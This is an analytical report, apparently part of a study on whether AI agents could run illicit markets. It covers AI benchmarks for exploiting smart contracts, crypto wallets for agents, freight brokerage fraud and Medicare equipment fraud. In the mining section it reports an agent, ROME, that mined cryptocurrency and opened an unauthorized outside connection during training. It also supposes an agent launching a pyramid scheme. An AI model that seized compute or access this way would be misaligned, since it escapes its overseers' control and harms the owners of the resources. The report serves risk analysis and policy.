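In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test based on 120 flaws found in past security reviews of smart contracts. The best model exploited 72% of the flaws in the attack part of the test, but the best score for finding flaws was 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* cautions that many widely used contracts have received much more scrutiny than those in the test. OpenZeppelin (2026), a contract auditing company, found that at least four flaws the test treats as severe could not be exploited in practice.

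*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) then tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after the models' release, so the models could not have read about them. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws used in the thefts, but no agent completed a profitable attack in any of the 110 pairings of an agent with a theft.

Different test conditions may explain why this looks inconsistent with the simulated $4.6 million, which also came from thefts the models should not have known about. Xiao and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts at each contract and gave the agents plenty of simulated money and background information. Peng and colleagues gave no hints and left the agents to gather much of what they needed. A real thief would face conditions closer to those in the second test.

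The zero may already be out of date, because Peng and colleagues finished testing on March 8, 2026, and AI performance can improve quickly. The best AI score on real freelance projects, for example, more than doubled between July and November. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents as a first filter and leaving harder judgments to human reviewers. This advice is sensible for the models they tested, though one of the three researchers works for BlockSec, a security company that would benefit if people followed it.

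### Mining that nobody ordered

Mining means contributing computing power to a cryptocurrency network in return for new coins. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reports that an agent called ROME began mining during training without being told to.

The first sign was a set of firewall alerts about network traffic typical of mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team suspected an intruder or a faulty setting. It then compared the alert times with the training records and found that the alerts matched periods when ROME was running code, and that ROME had started the activity itself. ROME had diverted processors from training to mining and, in one case, had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, neither of which its tasks required.

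This is stronger evidence of disobedience than a staged test, because the team was not looking for it. The team describes the behavior as an instrumental side effect of training, which fits the theory that agents will seek money and computing power because these help with almost any goal. But ROME's training material included commands that developers had posted on forums, so ROME might have repeated a mining command without having any use for the coins. An agent that was seeking resources should try to keep and spend what it earned, and the team describes no such attempt.

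ROME was also a long way from supporting itself. Suppose a processor costs $2 an hour to rent and mines 10 cents' worth of coins in that time. An agent that paid the rent would lose $1.90 an hour. At such prices, mining is profitable only if the agent uses someone else's computer without paying, and the owner can stop it. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the team responded by tightening ROME's restrictions and changing its training.

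### Should agents have wallets at all?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents access to crypto creates dangers that giving them a bank account does not. Their main example is an agent that is told to increase its holdings and decides to launch a pyramid scheme.

They divide the danger into "autonomy", "anonymity" and "automaticity". Autonomy means the scheme may be impossible to stop, because its contract stays on the blockchain and can attract victims even after the agent has gone. Anonymity means investigators may be unable to connect the contract to the agent, or even tell that an agent was responsible. Automaticity means a contract can guarantee payment, so strangers may work for an agent they have no reason to trust.

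Anonymity also makes it hard to say how much crypto crime involves AI. A blockchain records that money moved, but not who or what planned the theft. Firm evidence usually has to come from other sources, such as seized computers or an AI company's records. One documented case of crypto crime involving AI is that of North Korea's remote workers, who used AI tools and earned crypto.

Automatic enforcement might replace the threat of violence that held New York's waste cartel together. A smart contract could hold a deposit from each member of a cartel and confiscate it if the member cut prices. But the contract would need a reliable source of information about prices, and it could not bind a newcomer who had never paid a deposit. It might also leave a public record of the agreement for competition officials. Such a contract could therefore strengthen a small cartel that already had some protection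 from new competitors, but it would not have kept new competitors out of New York's waste industry.

Marino and Juels propose testing agents for harmful uses of crypto before giving them access to it. They also propose spending limits, wallets that need more than one approval, and contracts that can be switched off. These measures should work well for a careful owner, but a criminal would leave them out, and they have to be in place before an agent is abandoned.

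Outsiders can monitor and freeze funds without the owner's cooperation. Marino and Juels suggest that stablecoin companies could ask for proof of human approval, such as a face scan, when a payment looks unusual. But unusual payments are hard to identify. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small for most alerts based on value and too frequent for most alerts based on the number of payments. The busy wallet that Bitquery found on Base made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each, for a total of about $92,000. An alert set at $10,000 per payment would never have gone off.

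The main objection, which Marino and Juels acknowledge, is that crypto is less independent than its design suggests. Its ledgers are public, exchanges can identify customers, and users of a blockchain have occasionally agreed to reverse past transactions. Marino and Juels also accept that better safety training may make harmful agents rare. The first objection is weaker if an agent can earn, save and spend without using a company that can refuse it. This is technically possible today, but hardly any agents on x402 seem to do it, since nearly all payments there use USDC, whose issuer can block transfers. The payments would become much harder to control if agents moved to a currency without an issuer.

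Theft and mining on other people's computers have no customers or prices to control, so the ratings leave them out.

| Point | Selling services to agents | Issuing tokens | Trading | Exchanging crypto for ordinary money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | High | High | High, but low for the fastest trading | Low: an exchange needs banks and usually permission |
| Fragmentation | High among sellers, low among facilitators | High | High among traders, probably lower among those who profit | Probably low |
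| Inelastic demand | Probably low: developers can switch sellers | Low | Low: traders can go elsewhere | Medium: users need a way out but can compare exchanges |
| Weak regulator | High: payments are too small for most checks | High | Medium to high | Medium: enforcement varies by country |
| Can software do the whole job? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can money arrive without a named person? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on exchanges run by smart contracts | No, if the exchange follows the rules |
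| Who can expel a trader? | The stablecoin issuer and, in part, the facilitator | Nobody can remove the token, but a stablecoin issuer can freeze the proceeds | The exchange, if a company runs it | Regulators and banks |

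## Road freight brokerage in the United States

A freight broker finds a truck to carry a customer's goods and keeps the difference between what the customer pays and what the trucker accepts. The broker never handles the goods, and the work consists of phone calls, emails and website postings, so an AI agent can do most of it. Criminals have also been entering the trade for years, often without owning a truck.

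### How a load finds a truck

A shipper is a company with goods to move, and a carrier is a company that runs trucks. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) registers carriers and the brokers who connect them with shippers.

Suppose a factory in Ohio wants to send paint to Dallas. It asks several brokers for a price and accepts one broker's offer of $2,000. That broker phones carriers it knows or posts the job on a load board, a website where carriers look for work, and a carrier agrees to haul the paint for $1,740. The broker checks the carrier's registration and insurance and sends it a document confirming the price. A driver collects the paint, delivers it and gets a signature. The carrier bills the broker, and the broker bills the factory and keeps the $260 difference.

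Only the driver and the workers at the two loading docks have to meet in person. The broker may know the carrier only as a registration number, an email address and a voice on the phone. Declassified's essay *Is Freight Brokerage Broken?* argues that the system rewards speed and low prices, which leaves little time to check the other party's identity.

### Many small firms

FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) counts 787,189 active carriers at the end of 2023:

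| Vehicles | Carriers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 418,526 | 53% |
| 2 | 123,353 | 16% |
| 3 to 10 | 168,507 | 21% |
| 11 to 100 | 56,715 | 7% |
| More than 100 | 5,062 | 0.6% |
| None or not reported | 15,026 | 2% |

About 90% of carriers had ten vehicles or fewer. FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025 Overview* cites an American Trucking Associations figure of 91.5%. A quarter of the carriers in the official count move only their own goods, and a few run buses, but the market for hired trucks is still very fragmented.

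There were 28,351 brokers of general freight. If they were all the same size, the market would score 0.35 on the 10,000-point Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration. Their sizes vary widely, but even a broker with a fifth of the market would add only 400 points.

Many of the carriers are also short of money. Declassified describes a four-year freight recession that bankrupted hundreds of trucking companies. This matches Albanese's "supply" predictor.

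### What it costs to become a broker

A new broker pays $300 to apply for federal authority, plus a small annual fee. According to FMCSA's *Fees for the Unified Carrier Registration Plan and Agreement*, the annual fees rise by an average of 20% for 2027, which adds only $9 in the lowest bracket. Brokers must also file a form naming an agent to receive court papers in each state where they do business, which FMCSA expects to take ten minutes.

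The main cost of getting a broker's licence is providing $75,000 of security for the broker's debts. The broker can put the money in a trust fund or buy a bond from a surety, a company that promises to pay if the broker doesn't. At an annual premium of 4%, the bond would cost $3,000 a year, so a broker with decent credit could get a licence for less than $4,000. A broker the surety refused would have to put the full $75,000 in a trust fund.

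The bond reduced the number of brokers when Congress raised it to this level in 2013, but the effect did not last. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that there had been almost 22,000 brokerages that March and expected fewer than 14,000 by the end of the year. FMCSA counted 20,892 brokers in 2019 and 30,716 in 2022.

Fewer people are becoming brokers. AlphaLoops' *Authority Trends Analysis* (2026), a private tally of federal data, shows new broker licences falling from 795 in March 2022 to 213 in May 2026. The long slump in freight probably explains much of this, since the costs of entry hardly changed for most of that time. At the May 2026 rate, there would still be about 2,500 new brokers a year.

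### How long a shipper can wait

Trucking prices rose 10% between July and October 2026, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A price index alone can't show whether demand is inelastic, because that depends on how many shipments customers cancelled or postponed. The same rise could come from a shortage of trucks or a surge in orders.

How much a rise in freight prices matters to a shipper depends partly on the value of the cargo. If a $2,000 trip becomes 10% more expensive, the extra $200 adds 0.2% to the cost of $100,000 of electronics but 2% to the cost of $10,000 of bottled water. Urgency also matters. A grower with ripe strawberries can't wait a week for a cheaper truck, while a builder may be able to wait for gravel. Few shippers have a good substitute for trucks at short notice. Many factories and shops have no railway line, and railways carried only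 6% of American freight by weight in 2023, compared with 67% for trucks.

Demand for trucking as a whole is therefore probably inelastic over a few days or weeks, but demand for any one broker is elastic because the factory in Ohio can get another quote in minutes.

### What thieves take

Two kinds of fraud exploit the distance between the parties. In a fictitious pickup, a criminal uses deception to collect a load and steals it. In the other, often called double brokering, someone who has agreed to carry a load secretly passes it to another carrier. The goods may arrive safely, but the carrier that hauled them may never be paid. Because no cargo is stolen in that case, the loss is unlikely to appear in theft statistics.

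The most regular figures on cargo theft come from CargoNet, which collects reports from the United States and Canada and belongs to the insurance data company Verisk. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* gives the total for 2025. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) and *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026), and from Guthrie's *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (2026). Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) has the updated total.

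| Period | Incidents | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,594 | Nearly $725 million |
| January to March 2026 | 767 | $131.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | 677 | $304.6 million |
| July to September 2026 | 547 | $230.1 million |
| January to September 2026, updated | 2,072 | $718.9 million |

The updated total is higher than the sum of the three quarters, probably because some victims reported late. Thieves took almost as much in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, with far fewer thefts. They have become more selective, and the theft of a few multimillion-dollar loads of metal or computer equipment can now determine a quarter's losses.

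Claims Journal reports that fictitious pickups rose from 18% of incidents to roughly 25% in the third quarter. The share rose mostly because other thefts fell, while the number of fictitious pickups held steady. A quarter of 547 incidents is about 137. If the 18% refers to the same quarter of 2025, when there were about 816 incidents, the earlier number was about 147.

Verisk links part of this year's decline to fewer cases of a fraud in which criminals bought a reputable carrier, accepted loads in its name and never delivered them. Unlike Skyfall, which bought businesses for their customers, these criminals wanted the carriers' reputations.

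The Department of Transportation's report to Congress uses the same $725 million for 2025 cargo theft losses but cites experts' warnings that real losses may be 10 to 15 times higher, or about $7 billion to $11 billion, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *U.S. Cargo Theft Losses Hit $725M Amid AI Scams, DOT Report Warns* (2026). Companies often don't report thefts because they fear higher insurance premiums. The multiplier is a guess about unrecorded thefts, so it deserves less confidence than the $725 million figure.

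The department also warns of deepfakes and other AI-assisted scams, but physical theft still makes up more than two thirds of cases. Criminals are using AI as a tool in the AI-assisted cases, so these are not evidence of an agent stealing freight for itself.

### How much comes from abroad

Some of the fraud probably comes from outside the United States, though the share is uncertain. In an April notice, FMCSA (2026) reported a significant increase in apparent registration fraud, including stolen identities, hijacked accounts and the sale of carrier numbers, and said foreign actors may be behind some of it. Verisk found less activity by domestic criminal groups in early 2026, particularly in Texas and the Southeast, which would raise the foreign share even if foreign activity stayed the same.

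A group abroad still needs a truck in the United States, so it depends on someone local, as North Korea's remote workers do. Verisk expects thieves to concentrate on misdirecting shipments that honest carriers have already accepted. In those cases the driver, unlike the North Koreans' local helpers, may be innocent and believe the delivery is genuine.

### Fourteen years to enforce a bond

FMCSA has long known about weak bonds. In 2012 Congress ordered it to suspend brokers whose security fell below $75,000, but Land Line's *Long-awaited broker rule takes effect* (2026) reports that the rule carrying out that order came into force only on January 16, 2026. The final year of delay happened because FMCSA had decided to handle the filings only in its new registration system, which wasn't ready.

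Under the rule, a surety has two business days to tell the agency that a broker's security has fallen below the minimum. If the broker doesn't replace the money within seven business days of the agency's notice, it loses its authority to trade (FMCSA, 2026).

This will remove insolvent brokers sooner, but it won't pay many of their debts. A broker that arranges 20 loads a day at $1,740 each and pays carriers after a month, or 22 working days, would owe them about $766,000 at any time. The $75,000 bond covers less than a tenth of that. Carriers told FMCSA that the bond was too low, and small brokers said it was too high. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that FMCSA replied that only Congress could change it.

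### The applicant's face

The larger reform is Motus, the registration system that FMCSA opened to all carriers and brokers in late May 2026. Dills (2026) explains in *FMCSA's Motus* that dishonest applicants could easily hide who they were before the system opened. New applicants now have to photograph a government identity document and their own face. About 800,000 existing registrants must also prove their identity when they first use the system.

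This check has the same strengths and weaknesses as a bank's. The trade in carrier numbers also suggests that a registration doesn't always stay with the person who obtained it.

Motus also verifies each company's legal name, address, officials and ownership structure. FMCSA designed this check to prevent fraud, but it could also help competition officials. Since the Treasury exempted American companies from ownership reporting, Motus may hold some of the few federal records that could reveal that 100 brokerages have the same owner. Officials would find this only if FMCSA looked for such patterns and the declared owner was the real one.

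It is too early to credit Motus with the fall in thefts. Incidents were already falling in the first half of the year, and fictitious pickups, which better identity checks ought to reduce, have changed least. Verisk's prediction about misdirected shipments is also discouraging, because checking a carrier's identity does little good if the carrier is honest and the delivery address is false.

Another reform would let carriers see what the shipper paid. They already have a right to inspect the broker's record of a transaction, but FMCSA's *Transparency in Property Broker Transactions* notes that contracts often make them waive it. In November 2024, the agency proposed requiring brokers to disclose these records. It sent a revised proposal to the White House in August 2026, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker transparency proposal heads to OMB*, so a final rule is still some way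 off. Disclosure would make a resold load easier to spot, because the price and the names would not match.

Congress also made progress just before the August recess on a measure against carriers that escape a bad safety record by registering again under a new name, according to Betham (2026) in *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers*. Hadfield and Koh raised the same problem about AI agents erasing their records. A separate bill, the Combating Organized Retail Crime Act, was still pending in June, when Guthrie (2026), in *Gaining ground*, called it a potentially valuable tool against cargo theft. It would improve coordination between investigators but would not change who can become a broker.

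### Agents that already book freight

Legitimate brokers already use AI agents for this work. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American brokers, said in 2025 that its agents had carried out more than 3 million shipping tasks, including quoting prices and processing orders. Start-ups such as HappyRobot sell agents that phone carriers, negotiate rates and ask drivers where they are.

A task can be as small as answering one email, so 3 million tasks could mean far fewer loads. The number is also more than a year old and comes from a company with a reason to impress investors. But it covers routine work for paying customers, on a far larger scale than the shops and apps that agents have run. These agents had the advantage of starting inside a licensed company that already had shippers, carriers and credit.

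Fraud by people and automation by honest firms are both well documented in freight. The claim that an AI agent could operate as a broker outside anyone's control is an inference from the two. Software can do a broker's daily work, and false identities have passed the industry's checks, but neither fact shows that an agent could find shippers, get a bond and stay solvent without human help.

### What an agent would earn

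Running costs would not be much of an obstacle. At $40 a day for the agent, as in the earlier break-even example, and $3,000 a year for its bond, they come to about $338 a week. At $260 a load, two loads a week would cover them.

Finding the cash to operate is harder. If shippers pay after 45 days and carriers want their money after 30, an agent handling two loads a week has to advance about $7,500. It also has to win those shippers without any history or references of its own. Saul, the agent that ran a phone app, failed at this stage.

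The agent could lose much of its profit in negotiation. If a carrier talks it up by $100 on the Dallas load, the agent's margin falls by 38%. The weakness at modelling adversaries that METR found would matter here, because truckers haggle regularly. Newer models may be better at this. A firm price limit would prevent the worst mistakes, but a broker that never exceeds its limit will sometimes fail to find a truck.

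Theft is the most serious risk. The average stolen load with a documented value was worth $448,456 in the first nine months of 2026. If a contract made the agent's company responsible for such a loss, paying for it would take the margin on 1,725 loads, or more than 16 years of work at two loads a week. Brokers buy insurance against this, but an insurer will want to know who runs the company.

### Trucks, drivers and a name

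An agent operating as a carrier would have to pay for equipment. ATRI's *An Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), an industry study, finds that specialized fleets of up to 250 trucks spend 8 to 10 cents a mile on trailers. For a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year, that is $8,000 to $10,000, not including the tractor, fuel or driver. A broker leaves these costs to the carrier, along with loading, delivery and tire repairs.

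A broker needs its own legal identity and can't rely on the carrier for it. A human has to pass FMCSA's face check, a surety has to accept the company, and shippers normally pay into a bank account. A criminal who uses an agent can supply or borrow a name for all three. The agent would save him hours of calls and emails, but somebody would still have to drive the stolen goods away.

An abandoned brokerage could last longer. If its owner died, the agent might keep arranging loads for regular customers as long as it paid the surety and the carriers. FMCSA would have an occasional chance to notice the owner's absence, because it requires companies to update their details every two years and deactivates those that don't. An agent that disobeyed a living owner would be easier to stop, because the owner can ask FMCSA to revoke the registration.

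### Who could control the market

American shippers depend on trucking much as New York's garment makers did, but they can choose among hundreds of thousands of carriers. As in waste collection, easy entry also makes extra profit hard to keep.

An operator with many agents would find it hard to replace that choice. To own a tenth of the brokerages, it would need about 2,800, each with a bond, and would pay roughly $8.5 million a year in premiums. It would still have over 25,000 competitors, including the largest firms in the trade.

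Those large firms are better placed to gain power from AI. A big broker whose agents answer every request within seconds sees what thousands of shippers will pay and what thousands of carriers will accept. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a firm of AI agents might keep lowering its costs as it grows. If a large broker did so, smaller brokers could struggle to match its prices. The load boards could also gain power, since most small brokers and carriers need them to find each other and a board can close an account. Both possibilities are speculative, and dissatisfied shippers can still call carriers directly.

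The ratings separate brokers from the carriers that run the trucks.

| Point | Brokers | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | High for a human with decent credit, low for an agent alone | Medium: a truck, a driver and insurance cost far more than the licence |
| Fragmentation | High, though a few brokers are very large | High |
| Inelastic demand | Low for one broker, probably high for trucking as a whole in the short run | Low for one carrier, probably high for trucking as a whole in the short run |
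| Weak regulator | Medium: high until 2026, but identity and bond checks are now stricter | Medium: identity checks are stricter, but fraud persists |
| Can software do the whole job? | Almost: a human must pass the identity check and satisfy the surety | No |
| Can money arrive without a named person? | Hardly: shippers normally pay a registered company's bank account | Hardly, though the name may be borrowed |
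| Who can expel a trader? | FMCSA, the surety by withdrawing the bond, and in part the load boards | FMCSA, the insurer by withdrawing cover, and in part the load boards |

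## Medical equipment billed to Medicare

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, covers medical items that patients use at home, such as wheelchairs, braces and urinary catheters. Private companies supply the equipment and bill Medicare for it. Because someone else usually pays, patients have less reason than freight customers to look for a better price or to complain when goods go missing.

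Buyers in this market barely cut back when prices rise. The market has also attracted large-scale fraud, and one criminal organization allegedly billed Medicare for $10.6 billion.

### Who pays

Medicare sets a price for each item and generally pays 80% of it. The patient owes the other 20%, but many patients have private supplemental insurance that covers their share. Suppose a month's catheters cost $200. Medicare pays $160, and the patient pays $40, or nothing with supplemental insurance. If the price rose to $220, a patient with that insurance would still pay nothing and have no reason to order less.

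Suppliers can't exploit this by charging more, as New York's waste carters did, because Medicare sets the price. They can only bill for more items. In most trades, a firm has to cut its prices or find many more customers to sell ten times as much. But Medicare, as a third-party payer, rewards volume by paying as much for the thousandth box of catheters as for the first, unless someone questions the claims.

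A dishonest medical supplier can file false Medicare claims for products that no patient wants. It therefore avoids the problem faced by Luna and Saul, the agents that ran a shop and a phone app, which struggled because few people wanted to buy from them.

In early 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, noticed a worrying rise in catheter claims from 15 companies that had recently changed owners. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, the patients had not received catheters, their doctors had not ordered them, and the companies had not billed the patients directly. A patient who receives neither a catheter nor a bill may not notice anything wrong. CMS stopped paying the 15 companies and revoked their right to bill Medicare.

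### From enrolment to payment

A supplier must enrol before it can bill Medicare. To enrol, it must name its owners, get accredited by an approved organization and, normally, provide a $50,000 surety bond. Inspectors visit the premises, and the owners of a new supplier must give fingerprints.

Once the supplier has enrolled, a doctor can order equipment from it for a patient. For certain items, the doctor must first examine the patient face to face. The supplier delivers the item, keeps proof of delivery and sends Medicare an electronic claim that identifies the patient, the doctor and the product. Medicare's computers compare the claim with the program's records and usually approve or reject it within a month.

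| What needs checking | Main evidence | When Medicare usually checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the supplier | Application, fingerprints and site visit | Before the first claim |
| Whether the patient needs the item | Doctor's order and, for some items, an examination | After payment, if it audits the claim |
| Whether the item arrived | Supplier's proof of delivery | After payment, if it audits the claim |

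Medicare requires advance approval for some items, but for most items the supplier keeps the paperwork unless an auditor asks for it. The health department's inspector general audited catheters supplied between July 2021 and June 2022 and put improper payments at about $35.1 million. Some suppliers had no proper written order or proof of delivery, or had broken the rules on refills. Not all of this was fraud, since an honest company can lose a delivery slip. But the audit came out in February 2025, more than two and a half years after the last delivery, and a dishonest company could have closed long before then.

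Checking every document first would prevent more fraud, but patients would wait longer for equipment they need and honest suppliers would wait longer for their money.

### Operation Gold Rush

In June 2025 federal prosecutors announced Operation Gold Rush, the largest health care fraud case by loss that the Justice Department had ever charged. The IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025) describes an organization based in Russia and elsewhere that allegedly bought dozens of medical equipment companies that could already bill Medicare. It allegedly paid foreigners and others to act as nominee owners, who appear on paper as the owners while someone else is in control. It then allegedly submitted claims in the names of more than a million Americans whose identities it had stolen.

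CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025) gives the amounts:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claims submitted to Medicare | $10.6 billion |
| Payments Medicare had scheduled | $4.45 billion |
| Payments Medicare made | $41 million |
| Payments by supplemental insurers | $900 million |
| Money seized by June 2025 | $27.7 million |

Data analysts at the Justice Department and its partner agencies spotted the abnormal billing, and officials then put $4.41 billion in escrow. As a result, Medicare paid the organization less than 1% of the scheduled amount.

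Fraud controls explain only part of the gap between the $10.6 billion billed and the amount paid. A supplier can write any amount on a claim, but Medicare pays only its own price, and it rejects some claims for ordinary reasons. A fairer starting point is $5.35 billion, which combines the $4.45 billion that Medicare was about to pay with the $900 million that other insurers did pay. The organization received $941 million, about 18% of that. The controls stopped most of the money, but the organization still received more than the total value of cargo thefts recorded in the United States and Canada in 2025.

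Supplemental insurers lost about 22 times as much as Medicare, probably because they usually rely on Medicare's decision to approve a claim. Holding back Medicare's own payments was evidently not enough to protect them. If the $4.45 billion scheduled for payment was Medicare's 80% share, the patients' 20% share was about $1.11 billion, and supplemental insurers paid four fifths of that. One patient told The Spokesman-Review that his insurer had paid $3,100, or 20% of a fraudulent $15,500 bill.

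The controls on enrolment also failed, because officials had checked the companies when they first enrolled, before the organization bought them. When the authorities shut a company down, the organization allegedly bought another to replace it, so expelling a single supplier did not end the scheme.

### The people behind the companies

When prosecutors announced the case, 19 people faced charges and police had arrested 12 of them. Four were arrested in Estonia, and seven at American airports or the Mexican border. Seven of the 11 people charged in Brooklyn were still at large.

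Convictions since then show that the organization depended on people to move its money. The Department of Justice's *Brooklyn Banker Pleads Guilty to Laundering Proceeds of Medicare Fraud* describes a bank employee who opened accounts for people posing as the owners of medical equipment companies. He was the first bank employee the department's health care fraud unit had charged and convicted for this kind of laundering. In August 2026, a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for conspiring to launder more than $8 million, according to HHS-OIG's *Former Brooklyn Bank Manager Sentenced to Prison for Laundering Proceeds* (2026).

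A New York business owner who deposited money from five of the companies received a longer sentence, 37 months, although his case involved less than $1.5 million. The Department of Justice's *New York Business Owner Sentenced to Prison for Using Shell Companies* calls him a "fixer" for the organization. In a third case, an Ohio man admitted laundering about $3.4 million, according to the department's *Ohio Man Pleads Guilty to Laundering Health Care Fraud Proceeds* (2026).

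The most recent conviction is that of Juri Karunas, a courier and one of the men arrested in Estonia. He pleaded guilty in early December 2026 and is due to be sentenced in April 2027, McClallen (2026) reports in *Estonian Money Mule Pleads Guilty in $3 Million Medicare Fraud Laundering Scheme*. The companies' nominee owners and shop employees had collected paper checks from supplemental insurers and mailed them to him to deposit.

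Together these four cases account for about $16 million, less than 2% of what the insurers paid. Authorities had seized about 3% by June 2025. Stopping a payment is therefore far more effective than trying to recover it. Prosecutors have so far had more success against the people who handled the money than against whoever ran the scheme.

### Fake recordings and fake prescriptions

The use of AI is clearest in a separate case that prosecutors announced the same day. They charged five people, including two owners and executives of Pakistani marketing organizations, over $703 million in claims. According to CMS, the defendants allegedly used AI to create fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive products. They then allegedly sold the patients' information to laboratories and equipment companies, which billed for things the patients had not requested or did not need.

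| | Gold Rush | Fake recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | $10.6 billion | $703 million |
| Paid by all insurers | $941 million | $418 million |
| Share of claims paid | 9% | 59% |
| Money seized by June 2025 | $27.7 million | $44.7 million |

The smaller scheme had a far higher share of its claims paid, possibly because it was harder to notice. If each scheme had used 50 companies, the average company would have billed $212 million in Gold Rush and $14 million in the smaller scheme. Some of the smaller scheme's payments also came from Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with their own controls. It is unclear how much of the money depended on the recordings, because the defendants allegedly also had stolen patient data and controlled dozens of companies.

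Medicare's controls may be weaker than Gold Rush suggests. The June 2025 announcement covered $14.6 billion in alleged fraud across all cases, and Fortune (2025) reports that the government put actual losses at $2.9 billion, or 20%. If the $2.9 billion includes everything insurers paid in Gold Rush, losses in the other cases were nearly $2 billion on about $4 billion of claims, or roughly half.

Software can also fake evidence that a patient needs equipment. Law360's *Healthcare VP Gets 18 Months In $450M Medicare Scheme* reports that a former health care executive received an 18-month sentence in October 2026 over a $450 million scheme that used software to create false prescriptions for braces. Nothing suggests that the software was an AI agent, but a prescription or a recording is weaker evidence once a program can produce it in seconds. Calling the patient or the doctor would be a better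 check, though more expensive.

### Closing the door to new suppliers

On February 27, 2026, CMS stopped enrolling new medical supply companies nationwide for six months, with the option of extending the ban. The ban covered seven types of supplier and their new branches (VGM, *Trump Administration Announces Nationwide DMEPOS Enrollment Moratorium*, 2026), so even an honest company had to wait to open a branch. Such bans can last much longer than planned. CMS imposed one on home health agencies in parts of Florida and Illinois in 2013 and repeatedly extended it before letting it expire in January 2019.

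A ban on new suppliers would not by itself have stopped Gold Rush, which bought existing ones. It could even make existing suppliers more valuable to criminals. CMS partly closed this gap in January 2026 with a rule on changes of ownership. Foley & Lardner's *CMS’s New DMEPOS Enrollment Moratorium* explains that a supplier must apply again if its majority owner changes within 36 months of its enrolment or its last such change. The rule does not apply to a supplier that has kept the same majority owner for longer.

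The rule also affects honest owners who want to sell. JD Supra's *CMS Issues A Nationwide Moratorium On New Medicare Enrollment* warns that many sales may need to be restructured or delayed while new enrolments are blocked. An owner who falls ill two years after starting a company could find it hard to sell.

The best figures on results come from similar bans on home health agencies and hospices. *CMS Official Says Hospice, Home Health Moratoria Proving Effective* (Wolfson, 2026) reports that CMS refused about 250 agencies and 50 hospices in the first five months. The figures don't show how many of these applicants were dishonest.

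CMS has also been tightening the rules for suppliers that are already enrolled. Its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Home Health Prospective Payment System Proposed Rule* (2026) proposed making every revocation take effect from the date of the breach. At present, some take effect only 30 days after CMS sends notice. Under the proposal, if a supplier broke a rule in January and CMS revoked its enrolment in July, CMS could reclaim about six months of payments. Recovering the money would be much harder if the supplier had sent it abroad than if the supplier still had it. According to Wolfson's *Final Home Health Rule Brings 2.4% Payment Increase, More Enrollment Measures* (2026), the final rule, announced on November 4, strengthened the requirements for equipment suppliers that enrol or re-enrol.

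Accreditation and site visits remain useful because they require a company to have real premises and a person who can answer an inspector's questions. But they show only what the company looks like on the day of the visit, and reveal little about who will own it a year later or whether its claims will be true.

### Stopping payments

Payment suspension has the strongest record, since it stopped $4.41 billion from reaching the Gold Rush companies. CMS also reported suspending or revoking the billing privileges of 205 providers in the months before the June 2025 announcement.

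A mistaken suspension can ruin an honest supplier. Suppose a company spends $90,000 a month on stock, wages and rent, has $135,000 in savings and depends entirely on Medicare. If Medicare suspends payment, the company runs out of money in six weeks, before a seven-week investigation could clear it.

Suspensions by one insurer also need to apply at the others. TechTarget's *Medical supply companies banned in $3.4B fraud takedown* (2026) reports that CMS barred 11 medical supply companies from receiving payments under Medicare Parts C and D, which private insurers run. This extension is sensible, but the supplemental policies that lost the most money in Gold Rush are separate from both programs.

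The government now plans to add AI to its screening through a Health Care Fraud Data Fusion Center, which brings together analysts from several agencies. Data analysis worked well in Gold Rush, but finding a company that suddenly bills for an enormous number of catheters is easier than finding one false claim among many true ones. Suppose 1% of a million claims are fraudulent, and a screening program catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones:

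10,000 × 90% = 9,000 fraudulent claims flagged

990,000 × 2% = 19,800 honest claims flagged

More than two thirds of the flagged claims would be honest. Reviewers could identify and clear them, but the suppliers would wait longer for their money. Screening whole companies for sudden changes, as the analysts did in Gold Rush, should cause fewer delays.

It is too early to tell whether these measures have reduced fraud. The Department of Justice's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) reports over $6.5 billion in false claims for the June 2026 cases. This is less than half of the 2025 total, but more than the $4 billion left when Gold Rush is excluded from that total. Prosecutors often bring charges years after the first false claim, so the 2026 cases provide little evidence about the effect of rules that began that year.

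### What an agent could take over

There is no evidence that an autonomous AI agent has run a scheme like Gold Rush. In the recordings case, people allegedly used AI for one part of the work.

An agent could probably do much of the desk work in such a scheme, including claims, records and correspondence. The organization already did nearly all of its digital work on rented servers, but it needed people in the United States to own the companies on paper, work in the shops, open bank accounts and deposit checks. As in North Korea's remote-worker schemes, the people in the United States were also the easiest for American police to reach.

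An agent with no human behind it would fail at the first step, because it has no fingerprints to submit and cannot meet an inspector in person. A criminal who uses nominee owners could replace clerks with an agent, but would still need the people most likely to be caught.

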